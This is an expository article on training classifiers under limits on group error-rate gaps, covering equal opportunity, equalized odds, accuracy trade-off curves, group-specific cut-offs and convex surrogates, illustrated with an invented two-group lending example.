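# Training classifiers under limits on group error-rate gaps: relaxed equal opportunity, equalized odds and their cost in accuracy

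## Group error rates and the equal opportunity criterion

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories based on their recorded features. Banks use classifiers to pick out loan applicants who are likely to repay, and hospitals use them to flag x-rays that may show disease. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which a developer collects past cases with known outcomes and an algorithm searches for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Such a rule can have a low overall error rate and still miss qualified members of one group far more often than those of another. Over the past decade, researchers have worked out how to train classifiers under a limit on that difference, and how much the limit reduces accuracy.

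### Learning from labelled data

The labelled data consist of past cases with known outcomes. Each case has features $x$, such as income and credit history, and a label $y$, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. In lending, a positive is usually an applicant who repays. The classifier $f$ maps the features to a prediction of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), and a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest choice, 0-1 loss, is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction.

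The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the whole population,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right],$$

and with 0-1 loss this is the error rate. When $Y$ is the label that the developer really wants to predict, $R(f)$ is the target risk; the qualification matters because the labels on file are sometimes wrong. Nobody can observe a whole population, so training relies on a sample of $n$ labelled examples and on the average loss over that sample, the empirical risk. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, define empirical risk minimisation as the search, within a given family $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers, for one with the lowest empirical risk:

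$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Under 0-1 loss, the best classifier accepts a person exactly when the probability $p$ that someone with their features is positive is above one half. This rule minimizes errors because accepting is a mistake with probability $1-p$ and rejecting is a mistake with probability $p$. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, point out that the threshold changes when one mistake is worse than the other. A lender who loses more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan should require a repayment probability above one half.

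A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which discrimination law forbids adverse treatment, such as race, sex, religion or disability in the United States. A classifier's true positive rate on a group is the share of the group's truly positive members whom it accepts. Its false negative rate is the share of those same members whom it rejects, which equals one minus the true positive rate. Its false positive rate is the share of the group's truly negative members whom it accepts.

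### Two groups and one cut-off

An invented population has 2,000 people, half in group A and half in group B. The features divide each group into three cells, and everyone in a cell has the same chance of being positive.

| Group | Chance of being positive | People | Truly positive | Truly negative | Decision at a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 40 | accept |
| A | 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 | accept |
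| A | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 380 | reject |
| B | 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 20 | accept |
| B | 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 240 | reject |
| B | 0.15 | 400 | 60 | 340 | reject |

In group A, the classifier accepts 480 of the 500 positives, a true positive rate of 0.96, and 120 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.24. In group B, it accepts 180 of the 400 positives and 20 of the 600 negatives, for rates of 0.45 and 0.033. It makes 140 errors in group A and 240 in group B, a total of 380 in 2,000 (19.0%). No other rule based on these cells makes fewer errors, yet this one rejects 55% of the positives in group B, compared with 4% in group A.

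The difference comes from the middle cell of group B. Its 400 people include 160 positives, two fifths of all the positives in the group. Rejecting the whole cell produces 160 errors and accepting it would produce 240, so a method that minimizes errors rejects it. The middle cell of group A lies just on the other side of the cut-off, so its 120 positives are accepted. The decision does not depend on group membership, because the cut-off is the same for everyone and a missed positive counts as much as a wrongly accepted negative, regardless of group.

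The pattern does not depend on the coarse cells. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a calibrated score, meaning one whose values match the frequency of positives. With 50% positives in one group and 30% in the other, the false negative rates at a common cut-off of 0.5 are 28.2% and 52.6%.

Groups A and B are equally large. When one group is small, minimizing average loss creates a further problem, because minority groups contribute less to the training objective and so tend to have higher loss. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues call this representation disparity in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). If a group supplies 5% of the examples, halving its error rate from 40% to 20% lowers the average error rate by one point, and a rise of 1.1 points among everyone else would cancel the gain. The disparity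 can also grow as the model is retrained. In their simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and users left in proportion to the errors they met. Chance fluctuations shrank one group, retraining then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the first had almost vanished from the data.

Large gaps also occur in real data. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) trained decision trees on 1,344,936 LendingClub loans to predict default. Calibration was nearly identical across income brackets, but the model caught 72.8% of defaulters who earned under 50,000 dollars a year and only 56.0% of those who earned over 100,000. "Positive" here means default, so the gap favours high earners, whose risky loans are more often classified as safe. Income brackets are not protected groups, and training gave defaults about four times the weight of repaid loans, so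 the size of this gap is a poor guide to the gaps to expect by race or sex when all errors count equally.

Boddupalli also tried hiding income from the model. Removing it from the features reduced the gap from 16.9 percentage points to 7.5. Also removing the interest rate, which human underwriters had set lower for high earners, reduced the gap to 3.6, but loan size and home ownership still revealed some of the missing information. This is the usual result of what computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, because many features weakly related to a characteristic can together reveal it even when no single feature records it.

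In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that reads chest x-rays about as accurately as radiologists do. On a Spanish dataset, the rate of missed diagnoses differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest difference, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which had only 102 cases. CheXzero learned without diagnostic labels, so this is not a direct test of empirical risk minimisation, but it shows that a model can match experts on average and still miss some findings much more often in one protected group than another.

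### Equal opportunity

Researchers in educational testing met the problem half a century ago. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the idea of equal true positive rates to a 1973 paper by Cole, and report that work on such definitions seems to have stopped soon after 1976. Machine learning took the idea up again when Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave it the name equal opportunity. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's decision and $G$ for group membership. The classifier satisfies equal opportunity if

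$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) \;=\; \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

In the loan example, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whichever group they belong to. The criterion places no requirement on people who would default. The equal-opportunity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates among people who would repay, and it is 0.51 in the invented population. Exact equality is often too strict, and current work such as *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) only requires that the gap not exceed a fixed tolerance, written here as $\varepsilon$.

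Hardt and colleagues applied the criterion to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected characteristic. A score of 620 was a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. With that cut-off for every group, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. The scores also predicted default less accurately for the minority groups than for the white majority.

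Most earlier work had used demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues reject it for two reasons, both raised by Dwork and colleagues in 2012. One is that equal acceptance rates do not protect qualified people. Suppose a lender accepts the 0.9 cell of group A and the 0.15 cell of group B. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 40%, but their true positive rates are 0.72 and 0.15. This can happen without malice, since a lender with little data on a group may choose almost blindly within it. Barocas and colleagues add that these careless choices then leave the group with a bad track record.

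The other reason is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. A rule that made no mistakes would accept 500 people from group A and 400 from group B. Its acceptance rates of 50% and 40% would violate demographic parity, even though its true positive rate would be 1 in both groups. A perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity, so a developer can move towards that criterion by predicting better. In the credit data, the lender also lost less than a quarter as much profit under equal opportunity as under demographic parity.

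A short piece of algebra in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) makes the difference between the criteria exact. If $\pi$ is the share of positives in a group, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \pi \cdot \text{true positive rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false positive rate}.$$

The difference in acceptance rates between two groups therefore combines the differences in their true positive rates, false positive rates and shares of positives. In the invented population, the acceptance rates are 60% and 20%. Of the 40 percentage points between them, 25.5 come from the true positive rates, 10.3 from the false positive rates and 4.2 from group A's larger share of positives. The parts can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a regulator who sees only that acceptance rates match cannot conclude anything definite about missed positives.

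Equalized odds, the stricter criterion in the same 2016 paper, requires both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to be equal across groups. False positives matter most where a positive prediction harms the person. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to assess defendants before trial. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the figures that the news organisation ProPublica published. The false positive rate was 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, while the false negative rate was 28.0% for black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

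*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2018) disputes that unequal error rates are a sign of unfair treatment. It observes that groups generally differ in how risk is distributed among their members, so a single cut-off will typically produce different error rates. On this view, the rates reflect the shape of those distributions more than the quality of the decisions. In the invented population, for example, a single cut-off produces the gap of 0.51, and someone who saw only the two true positive rates could not tell this rule from one that deliberately held group B to a higher standard. Barocas and colleagues reply that the rates still show whom the mistakes harm, and that the harm may fall on groups that are already disadvantaged. The two sides disagree less about the statistics than about what a decision-maker owes to people who would have succeeded but do not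 look likely to. Hardt and colleagues themselves say that violating their criterion is a reason to look closer but does not prove unfairness, that meeting it does not prove fairness, and that neither result means much if the labels are unreliable.

### Before, during or after training

A developer can limit the gap at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, and any standard algorithm can then use the result. Post-processing adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model, usually with a separate cut-off for each group. The methods covered below add the limit to the learning problem, so that during training the algorithm searches for a model with both low error and a small gap. According to the survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this approach typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

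To train a classifier under a limit on the gap in error rates between groups, the developer needs control of the training process and access to the raw data, including each person's group. The training algorithm needs these group labels to measure the gap, whether the finished classifier is group-aware (allowed to use group membership when it predicts) or group-blind (not allowed to).

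## The constrained learning problem and how the tolerance trades against risk

Constrained training looks for the lowest risk among the classifiers whose equal-opportunity gap is small enough. If $\mathrm{TPR}_A(f)$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_B(f)$ are the true positive rates of a classifier $f$ on the two groups, the problem is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\mathrm{TPR}_A(f) - \mathrm{TPR}_B(f)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

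The tolerance $\varepsilon$ ranges from 0, which requires the groups' rates to be exactly equal, to 1, which imposes no limit because two rates can never differ by more than 1. Each value in between has a lowest achievable error rate. A developer who knows how that rate changes with $\varepsilon$ can see how much a smaller gap would raise it before choosing a tolerance.

### A gap between losses

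Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, state the limit in a more general form. They take the expected loss on the positives of each group $g$,

$$L^{+}_{g}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid Y=1, G=g\right],$$

and call a model $\varepsilon$-fair if $|L^{+}_{A}(f) - L^{+}_{B}(f)| \le \varepsilon$. Under 0-1 loss, $L^{+}_{g}$ is the group's false negative rate, and the difference between the groups is the equal-opportunity gap again. Donini and colleagues call it DEO, for difference of equal opportunity.

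The choice of loss determines which gap is limited. Many models compute a score and accept anyone whose score is above zero. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 1 and 0, the linear loss $(1 - y f(x))/2$ limits the difference between the mean scores of group A's positives and group B's positives to $2\varepsilon$. The general definition is attractive mainly because averages are much easier to handle in computation than counts of acceptances. However, limiting the gap in average scores is not the same as limiting the gap in acceptance rates, because groups with equal average scores can still have different shares of people above zero.

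In practice, Donini and colleagues replace each expectation with an average over the training data and loosen the tolerance slightly to allow for sampling error. The trade-off is easiest to see in a fully known population, such as the invented groups A and B.

### Differences and ratios

A limit can also apply to the ratio of two rates. The best-known example is the American four-fifths rule, which treats it as a warning sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) traces the rule to a Californian employment commission in 1971 and classes it with demographic parity. The rule compares selection rates regardless of who is qualified, so it doesn't directly limit error rates. As with demographic parity, a lender can pass it while rejecting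 most of one group's qualified applicants, and a perfect classifier can fail it if the groups' shares of positives differ enough.

A developer can limit the ratio of true positive rates instead of their difference, and the choice matters most when those rates are low. Rates of 0.95 and 0.85 differ by 0.10, as do rates of 0.15 and 0.05, but the ratio is 0.89 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. A scholarship programme with very few places might accept at most 8% of the qualified applicants from any group, so a tolerance of 0.10 on the difference would have no effect.

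*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that a limit on the ratio of true positive rates or selection rates is equivalent to a limit on a weighted error rate, whose weights depend on the required ratio. According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), the best classifier under a limit on either ratios or differences is the unconstrained one with adjusted cut-offs. Most work on equal opportunity still uses differences, which are mathematically simpler.

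### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve $R^*(\varepsilon)$ is the lowest risk that any classifier in the family can reach with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. It never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows, because every classifier that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. It is flat once $\varepsilon$ exceeds the gap of the unconstrained optimum, because that optimum then meets the limit. In the invented population the unconstrained gap is 0.51, so a tolerance of 0.6 does not increase the lowest achievable risk.

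The curve is also convex, provided the developer may use randomised classifiers. Suppose a fair coin decides, for each applicant, whether to apply the best classifier for a tolerance of 0.1 or the best one for 0.3. The mixture's error rate is the average of the two classifiers' error rates. Each group's true positive rate is also an average, so the gap is at most 0.2. The best classifier for a tolerance of 0.2 therefore has an error rate no higher than the mixture's. So each further cut in the tolerance raises the lowest achievable error rate by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size.

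Menon and Williamson prove convexity for limits on differences, but their proof does not cover ratios. They also show that when the features take finitely many values, the constrained problem is a linear program. Its objective and limits are linear, and standard software finds the optimum quickly. The unknowns are the probabilities of accepting each kind of applicant, six in total for groups A and B.

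The slope of the curve is minus the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the price put on violating the constraint:

$$\frac{dR^*}{d\varepsilon} = -\lambda.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.10, allowing one more percentage point of gap lowers the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. At a kink, where the slope changes abruptly, $\lambda$ can take any value between those on the two sides.

The curve's steepness depends on whose decisions have to change. For someone with a probability $p$ of being positive, reversing the better decision raises the expected number of errors by $|2p-1|$, which is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.8 at $p = 0.9$. The rise in the overall error rate is the sum of these increases over everyone whose decision changes, divided by the size of the population.

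Menon and Williamson derive a general version of this formula and illustrate it with selection rates and a single feature. When the feature determines the label exactly, every reversal adds one full error and the sloping part of the curve is a straight line. The curve bends when the chance of being positive rises smoothly with the feature, because the first reversals affect people close to the cut-off. In this second kind of data, which is far more common, the first small reduction in the gap barely lowers accuracy.

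### The cheapest reversals first

Four changes to the unconstrained classifier would narrow the gap between groups A and B. The table shows the effect of each change when made in full.

| Change | Extra errors | Gap closed | Rise in error rate per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject A's 0.6 cell (200 people) | 40 | 0.24 | 0.083 |
| Accept B's 0.4 cell (400 people) | 80 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| Reject A's 0.9 cell (400 people) | 320 | 0.72 | 0.222 |
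| Accept B's 0.15 cell (400 people) | 280 | 0.15 | 0.933 |

The best classifier makes these changes in the order of the last column and stops when the gap meets the tolerance. The two middle cells are equally far from one half, so reversing one decision in either adds 0.2 expected errors. Rejecting someone from A's 0.6 cell narrows the gap more for that same increase in error. It removes an expected 0.6 of a positive from 500, which lowers A's true positive rate by 0.0012, while accepting someone from B's 0.4 cell adds an expected 0.4 of a positive out of 400, which raises B's rate by 0.0010.

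| Tolerance | Accepted from A's 0.6 cell | Accepted from B's 0.4 cell | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 400 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 19.0% |
| 0.27 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 400 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 21.0% |
| 0.10 | 0 of 200 | 170 of 400 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 22.7% |
| 0 | 0 of 200 | 270 of 400 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 23.7% |

The curve has two straight stretches, with a slope of $-0.083$ between tolerances of 0.51 and 0.27 and $-0.10$ from there down to 0. Exact equality raises the error rate by a total of 4.7 percentage points. In the first stretch, where the error rate rises more slowly, the gap narrows only because the classifier turns away 120 people in group A who would have repaid, and nobody in group B gains a loan.

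In the second stretch, the lender accepts part of B's 0.4 cell. The cell's 400 members have identical recorded data, so the lender has to pick the 170 or 270 at random.

### Separate cut-offs for the two groups

The same answer comes out of a general rule for the best group-aware classifier. Suppose that group B is the worse served. Pricing the gap at $\lambda$ turns the constrained problem into the minimization of

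$$R(f) + \lambda\left(\mathrm{TPR}_A(f) - \mathrm{TPR}_B(f)\right),$$

which the developer can solve one applicant at a time. Accepting instead of rejecting someone with probability $p$ changes the expected number of errors by $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. If the person belongs to group B, acceptance also raises $\mathrm{TPR}_B$. The rise is in proportion to $p/P(Y=1,B)$, where $P(Y=1,B)$ is the share of the whole population who are positive members of group B. At the price $\lambda$, it is worth $\lambda p / P(Y=1,B)$. Acceptance therefore pays when

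$$1 - 2p - \frac{\lambda p}{P(Y=1,B)} \le 0.$$

In group A the last term changes sign, because raising A's rate widens the gap. Solving for $p$ gives the two rules:

$$\text{in B, accept if } p \ge \frac{1}{2 + \lambda/P(Y=1,B)}; \qquad \text{in A, accept if } p \ge \frac{1}{2 - \lambda/P(Y=1,A)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ both cut-offs are one half. As $\lambda$ rises, the cut-off falls for B and rises for A. In the invented population $P(Y=1,B)$ is 0.20 and $P(Y=1,A)$ is 0.25, so at $\lambda = 0.10$ the cut-offs are 0.4 for B and 0.625 for A. The lender rejects A's 0.6 cell because it falls below A's cut-off. B's 0.4 cell lies exactly on its cut-off, where accepting and rejecting are equally good, so the lender can accept whatever share of that cell brings the gap to the tolerance. The same $\lambda = 0.10$ applies to every tolerance from 0 to 0.27 because the curve is straight there.

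Each cut-off also corresponds to a weighting of the two types of error. At $\lambda = 0.10$, a missed positive counts as 1.5 errors in group B and 0.6 in group A, while a wrongly accepted negative counts as 1 in both. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that training with suitable group-specific error weights, and no explicit constraint, leads to the constrained optimum.

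Hardt and colleagues had already worked out the best classifier under exact equality, and Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues later gave a constructive formula for its cut-offs. Menon and Williamson solved the problem for approximate limits. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that group-specific cut-offs remain optimal in a broader setting, possibly with randomisation for people exactly on the cut-off, as in B's 0.4 cell.

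These results suggest a simple procedure. The developer estimates each person's chance of being positive with an ordinary method such as logistic regression, applies the cut-offs, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the gap is acceptable, without retraining the model. When group membership is unavailable at prediction time, a second model estimates it from the features. Menon and Williamson tested the procedure on a German credit dataset, limiting the difference in selection rates between people above and below the age of 25. It was generally competitive with a method that builds a limit into training, and made fewer errors under the strictest limits. Its performance depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are. On simulated data it did slightly worse than the other method under strict limits, apparently because logistic regression could not represent the true boundary between positives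 and negatives. Adding squared terms to the features reversed the result.

### A limit or a penalty

Instead of setting a limit, a developer can add the gap to the objective as a penalty. del Barrio and colleagues list both forms as standard. The penalised problem is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; R(f) + \lambda \cdot \Phi\left(\mathrm{TPR}_A(f) - \mathrm{TPR}_B(f)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is a function such as the absolute value or the square. Training software usually handles a penalty more easily than a limit. The drawback is that nobody can read the eventual gap off the weight $\lambda$.

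With the absolute value, every tolerance has a weight at which the optimal values of the two problems agree, up to the constant $\lambda\varepsilon$. But Menon and Williamson caution that a solution of the penalised problem may not satisfy the original limit, as the invented population shows. For weights below 0.083, the penalty changes nothing and the gap stays at 0.51. Between 0.083 and 0.10 the gap is 0.27, and above 0.10 it is 0. A developer who wants a gap of 0.10 will not find it by trying different weights, because it is available only at a weight of exactly 0.10, where every gap from 0 to 0.27 gives the same penalised risk.

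In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study such penalties for a lender who chooses whom to accept at each credit score. They prove that an absolute-value penalty with a large enough finite weight gives the same decisions as exact equality. Under other convex penalties, such as the square, the policy moves from the unconstrained one at $\lambda = 0$ towards the exactly equal one as $\lambda$ grows without bound. In the invented population, a squared penalty with a weight of 0.5 gives a gap of 0.10, and doubling the weight halves the gap. No finite weight brings the gap to 0, because the square of a small gap is too small to justify reversing even a decision whose reversal loses little accuracy.

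The choice between a tolerance and a penalty weight therefore depends partly on who has to understand the number. A regulator and an engineer can read a tolerance of 0.10 the same way, but a penalty weight has no fixed meaning outside the dataset and penalty function it was chosen for.

### A ceiling on the cost

A developer can bound the cost of closing a gap without knowing anyone's probability of being positive. Suppose a classifier has true positive rates $t_A > t_B$ and a gap of $\varepsilon = t_A - t_B$. The developer now holds a lottery among the accepted members of group A and rejects each with probability $\varepsilon/t_A$. Group A's true positive rate falls to

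$$t_A\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{t_A}\right) = t_A - \varepsilon = t_B,$$

which closes the gap. The lottery rejects positives who make up a share $\varepsilon \cdot P(Y=1,A)$ of the population, and each is a new error. It also rejects some negatives whom the classifier had wrongly accepted, and this removes errors. Hence

$$R^*(0) \;\le\; R^*(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \cdot P(Y=1,A),$$

where A is the group that the best classifier for tolerance $\varepsilon$ serves better.

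For the unconstrained classifier in the invented population, the bound permits the error rate to rise by $0.51 \times 0.25$, or 12.75 percentage points. The lottery raises it by 9.6 points. The best classifier that closes the gap raises it by only 4.7, because it selects the people whose rejection or acceptance adds the least error. With a starting gap of 0.10, the bound is 2.5 points and the actual increase is 1.0.

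When positives are rare, closing a gap in detection rates can raise the overall error rate only slightly. If 1% of a population has a disease, closing any such gap adds at most one percentage point. But declaring everyone healthy would have an error rate of only 1%, so in such cases the overall error rate is a poor measure of how much the constraint harms the classifier's performance.

The bound also limits how fast the minimum risk can fall as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows. The risk curve is convex, so its slope is steepest at $\varepsilon = 0$, and even there its magnitude is at most $P(Y=1,A)$. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* reaches a matching result by finding when the cut-offs become trivial. At $\lambda = P(Y=1,A)$, group A's cut-off is 1, and the classifier rejects everyone in the group who is not certain to be positive.

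Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, prove a similar bound for equalized odds. Their Lemma 4 concerns a classifier whose true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by at most $\alpha$ between two groups. Changing its decisions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the decision and the group, can remove both gaps while adding at most $\alpha$ to the error rate. The lottery removes only the true positive rate gap, but its bound includes the factor $P(Y=1,A)$. Without that factor, a gap of 0.10 could raise the error rate by ten percentage points instead of 2.5.

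The lemma is nearly uninformative when the gaps are large. For the unconstrained classifier on groups A and B, it allows a rise of 51 points, although rejecting everyone would equalise all the rates with a rise of 26. Woodworth and colleagues apply the lemma after training under an approximate limit, when the gaps are already small enough for it to be informative.

### Group-blind, deterministic and restricted classifiers

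The cut-off rule and the lottery both use group membership at the moment of decision, which the law or the developer's own policy may forbid. A group-blind classifier has to rely on what the features reveal about membership. Let $q$ be the probability that a positive person with given features belongs to group B. The best group-blind classifier, which Menon and Williamson derive in a slightly different notation, accepts when

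$$p \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\left(\dfrac{q}{P(Y=1,B)} - \dfrac{1-q}{P(Y=1,A)}\right)}.$$

If the features determine group membership, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the formula gives the two group-aware cut-offs. The classifier then uses proxies to favour group B as much as a group-aware one would. If the features reveal less about membership, achieving equality raises risk more. A group-aware developer can always ignore membership, so the group-blind curve can never lie below the group-aware one.

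The difference can be large. Suppose the 0.9 cells of groups A and B have the same recorded features, as do the two middle cells and the two bottom cells. A group-blind lender can then distinguish only three kinds of applicant, with repayment probabilities of 0.90, 0.47 and 0.10. Accepting only the top kind gives the lowest error rate, 21.0%, with a gap of 0.27.

To reach exact equality, the lender has to accept everyone of the middle kind, which contains more of group B's positives, and reject 41% of the top kind at random. Some people with a 90% chance of repaying are therefore refused loans, while people with a 47% chance get them. The error rate rises by 11.8 points to 32.8%, compared with 23.7% for a group-aware lender. This rise exceeds the 6.75-point ceiling that the lottery argument would give, because this lender cannot confine the lottery to group A.

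Without randomisation, the lender has to accept or reject each of the six original cells as a whole, so the curve becomes a step function. At a tolerance of 0.11, the lowest error rate is 23.0%, close to the randomised optimum of 22.6%. At 0.10 it jumps to 37.0%, because the best remaining choice is to accept everyone in group B. At 0 the only options are to accept everybody or reject everybody, and the better is to reject everybody, with an error rate of 45%.

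Coarse cells exaggerate the effect, which disappears when the probabilities are spread continuously. Woodworth and colleagues nevertheless note that for many populations and families of models, no deterministic classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly unless it gives everyone the same decision. The alternative is a lottery, which treats applicants with identical files differently, and a lender may find that hard to defend.

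The cut-off rule assumes that the developer knows each person's true probability and may use any classifier. With a restricted family of models, the curve still never rises as the tolerance increases, and it still flattens out. But if the family excludes mixtures and lotteries, the curve may not be convex and the ceiling may not hold. The best constrained model may also be very different from the best unconstrained one.

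In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, half the population is positive. Group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and a single other feature matches it 90% of the time, independently of the group once the label is known. The developer may use only one of the two. Without a limit on the gap, the best choice is group membership, which has an error rate of 5% but the largest possible gap, because the classifier accepts every positive in one group and none in the other. Adjusting its output afterwards to equalise the rates reduces it to guessing, with an error rate of 50%, because the output contains only group membership. Training under the constraint would have selected the other feature, which has an error rate of 10% and no gap.

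With 0-1 loss, the failure occurs even when the developer may use both features, because the most accurate classifier ignores the weaker one. The developer would avoid it by keeping a full estimate of each person's probability from both features. Applying cut-offs afterwards is safe only when the first model preserves the information the constrained classifier will need.

### Estimating the best achievable curve

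When a trained classifier loses five percentage points of accuracy under a limit, the loss could come from the population or from the training method. Telling the two apart requires the trade-off curve. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* gives a method for estimating this curve for group-aware classifiers without training a constrained model or using features. The method needs only each person's group and soft label, which is a probability of being positive rather than a yes or no. The calculation for groups A and B above used the same inputs.

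The method splits the list into two parts. It uses the first to estimate the share of the population who are positive members of each group, which fixes both cut-offs for any given $\lambda$. It uses the second to estimate the error rate and the gap that those cut-offs produce. Because the gap shrinks as $\lambda$ rises, the method can find the $\lambda$ that matches a given tolerance by repeatedly halving the range between 0 and the larger of $P(Y=1,A)$ and $P(Y=1,B)$. It assumes that the probabilities are distributed continuously, which rules out a block of people exactly on a cut-off, such as B's 0.4 cell. The precision of the estimated cut-offs grows with the square root of the sample size, and the estimates are least reliable for a group with few positives.

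On synthetic and real data, the estimated curve generally lay below the results of recent algorithms for fair classification, as a true optimum should. The paper attributes the exceptions to a competing method that optimises a different lower bound. The true probabilities are unknown for the Adult census dataset, so a logistic regression supplied the soft labels. The estimated curve still lay below the results of every competing algorithm on that dataset.

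Passing that last test is only weak evidence that the curve is correct. If the model behind the soft labels is overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0 and 1, the estimated error rates will be too low, and the curve will lie below every real classifier even if it is wrong. A developer who finds a classifier far above the estimated curve should therefore check the calibration of the soft labels before blaming the training method.

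## Replacing error counts with convex surrogates

With a restricted family of models, a developer cannot rely on the cut-off rule and has to search for the best parameters under the constraint. The exact constraint makes that search hard, so most methods replace the error count with a surrogate, which is a smooth or convex function.

### Why the exact constraint is hard

A linear model computes a score $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$ from a weight vector $w$ and an intercept $b$, and accepts everyone whose score is above zero. A small change in the parameters shifts every score slightly, but a group's true positive rate stays constant until the score of one of its positives crosses zero, and then it jumps. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the objective fastest, but the rate has no such direction between jumps.

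The set of permitted models is also non-convex, meaning that a point between two of its members can lie outside it. Suppose a model accepts everyone above a cut-off on a single feature. Group A has two positives, with values of 1 and 4, and group B has two, with values of 2 and 3. At a cut-off of 0.5 both groups have a true positive rate of 1, and at 2.5 both have a rate of 0.5, so neither cut-off produces a gap. Halfway between them, at 1.5, the rates are 0.5 for group A and 1 for group B, a gap that breaks any limit below 0.5. On a non-convex set, a solver can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

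One alternative is to keep the exact constraint and treat each decision as a variable that equals 0 or 1. Olfat and Aswani (2017) tried this in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* with two commercial solvers, limiting the difference in selection rates at several cut-offs at once. This approach was too slow to be practical except on very small datasets.

For equalized odds, Woodworth and colleagues prove that no reformulation makes the training problem easy in the worst case. Their theorem uses labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. This loss is zero when the score $f(x)$ has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise rises linearly as $y f(x)$ falls, so it is convex in the score. Let $L^*$ be the lowest hinge loss of any linear model whose decisions satisfy equalized odds exactly. The task is to find a classifier, not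 necessarily linear and possibly randomised, with a hinge loss of at most $L^* + \eta$ and gaps of at most $\alpha$ in both true and false positive rates. This takes exponential time in the worst case when $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are below 1/8.

The theorem assumes that refuting random $K$-XOR formulas is computationally hard. Such a formula is a random list of equations, each requiring the sum of $K$ binary variables to be odd or to be even. Refuting it means certifying that no choice of values satisfies nearly all the equations.

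The proof takes a classification problem that is hard under this assumption and uses it as one of the two groups. The other group contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a classifier with low loss and nearly equal error rates across the groups must also be accurate on the hard group. The argument uses both error rates, so the theorem does not cover equal opportunity alone, under which a classifier could match a high true positive rate by accepting everyone in the hard group.

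### Comparing mean scores

Donini and colleagues make the problem convex by using the hinge loss in the objective and a linear loss in the constraint. The hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a low average hinge loss guarantees a low error rate. The constraint subtracts one group's average loss from the other's, and the difference between two convex functions is usually not convex. A linear loss keeps this difference linear, and the constraint then compares the mean scores of the two groups' positive examples.

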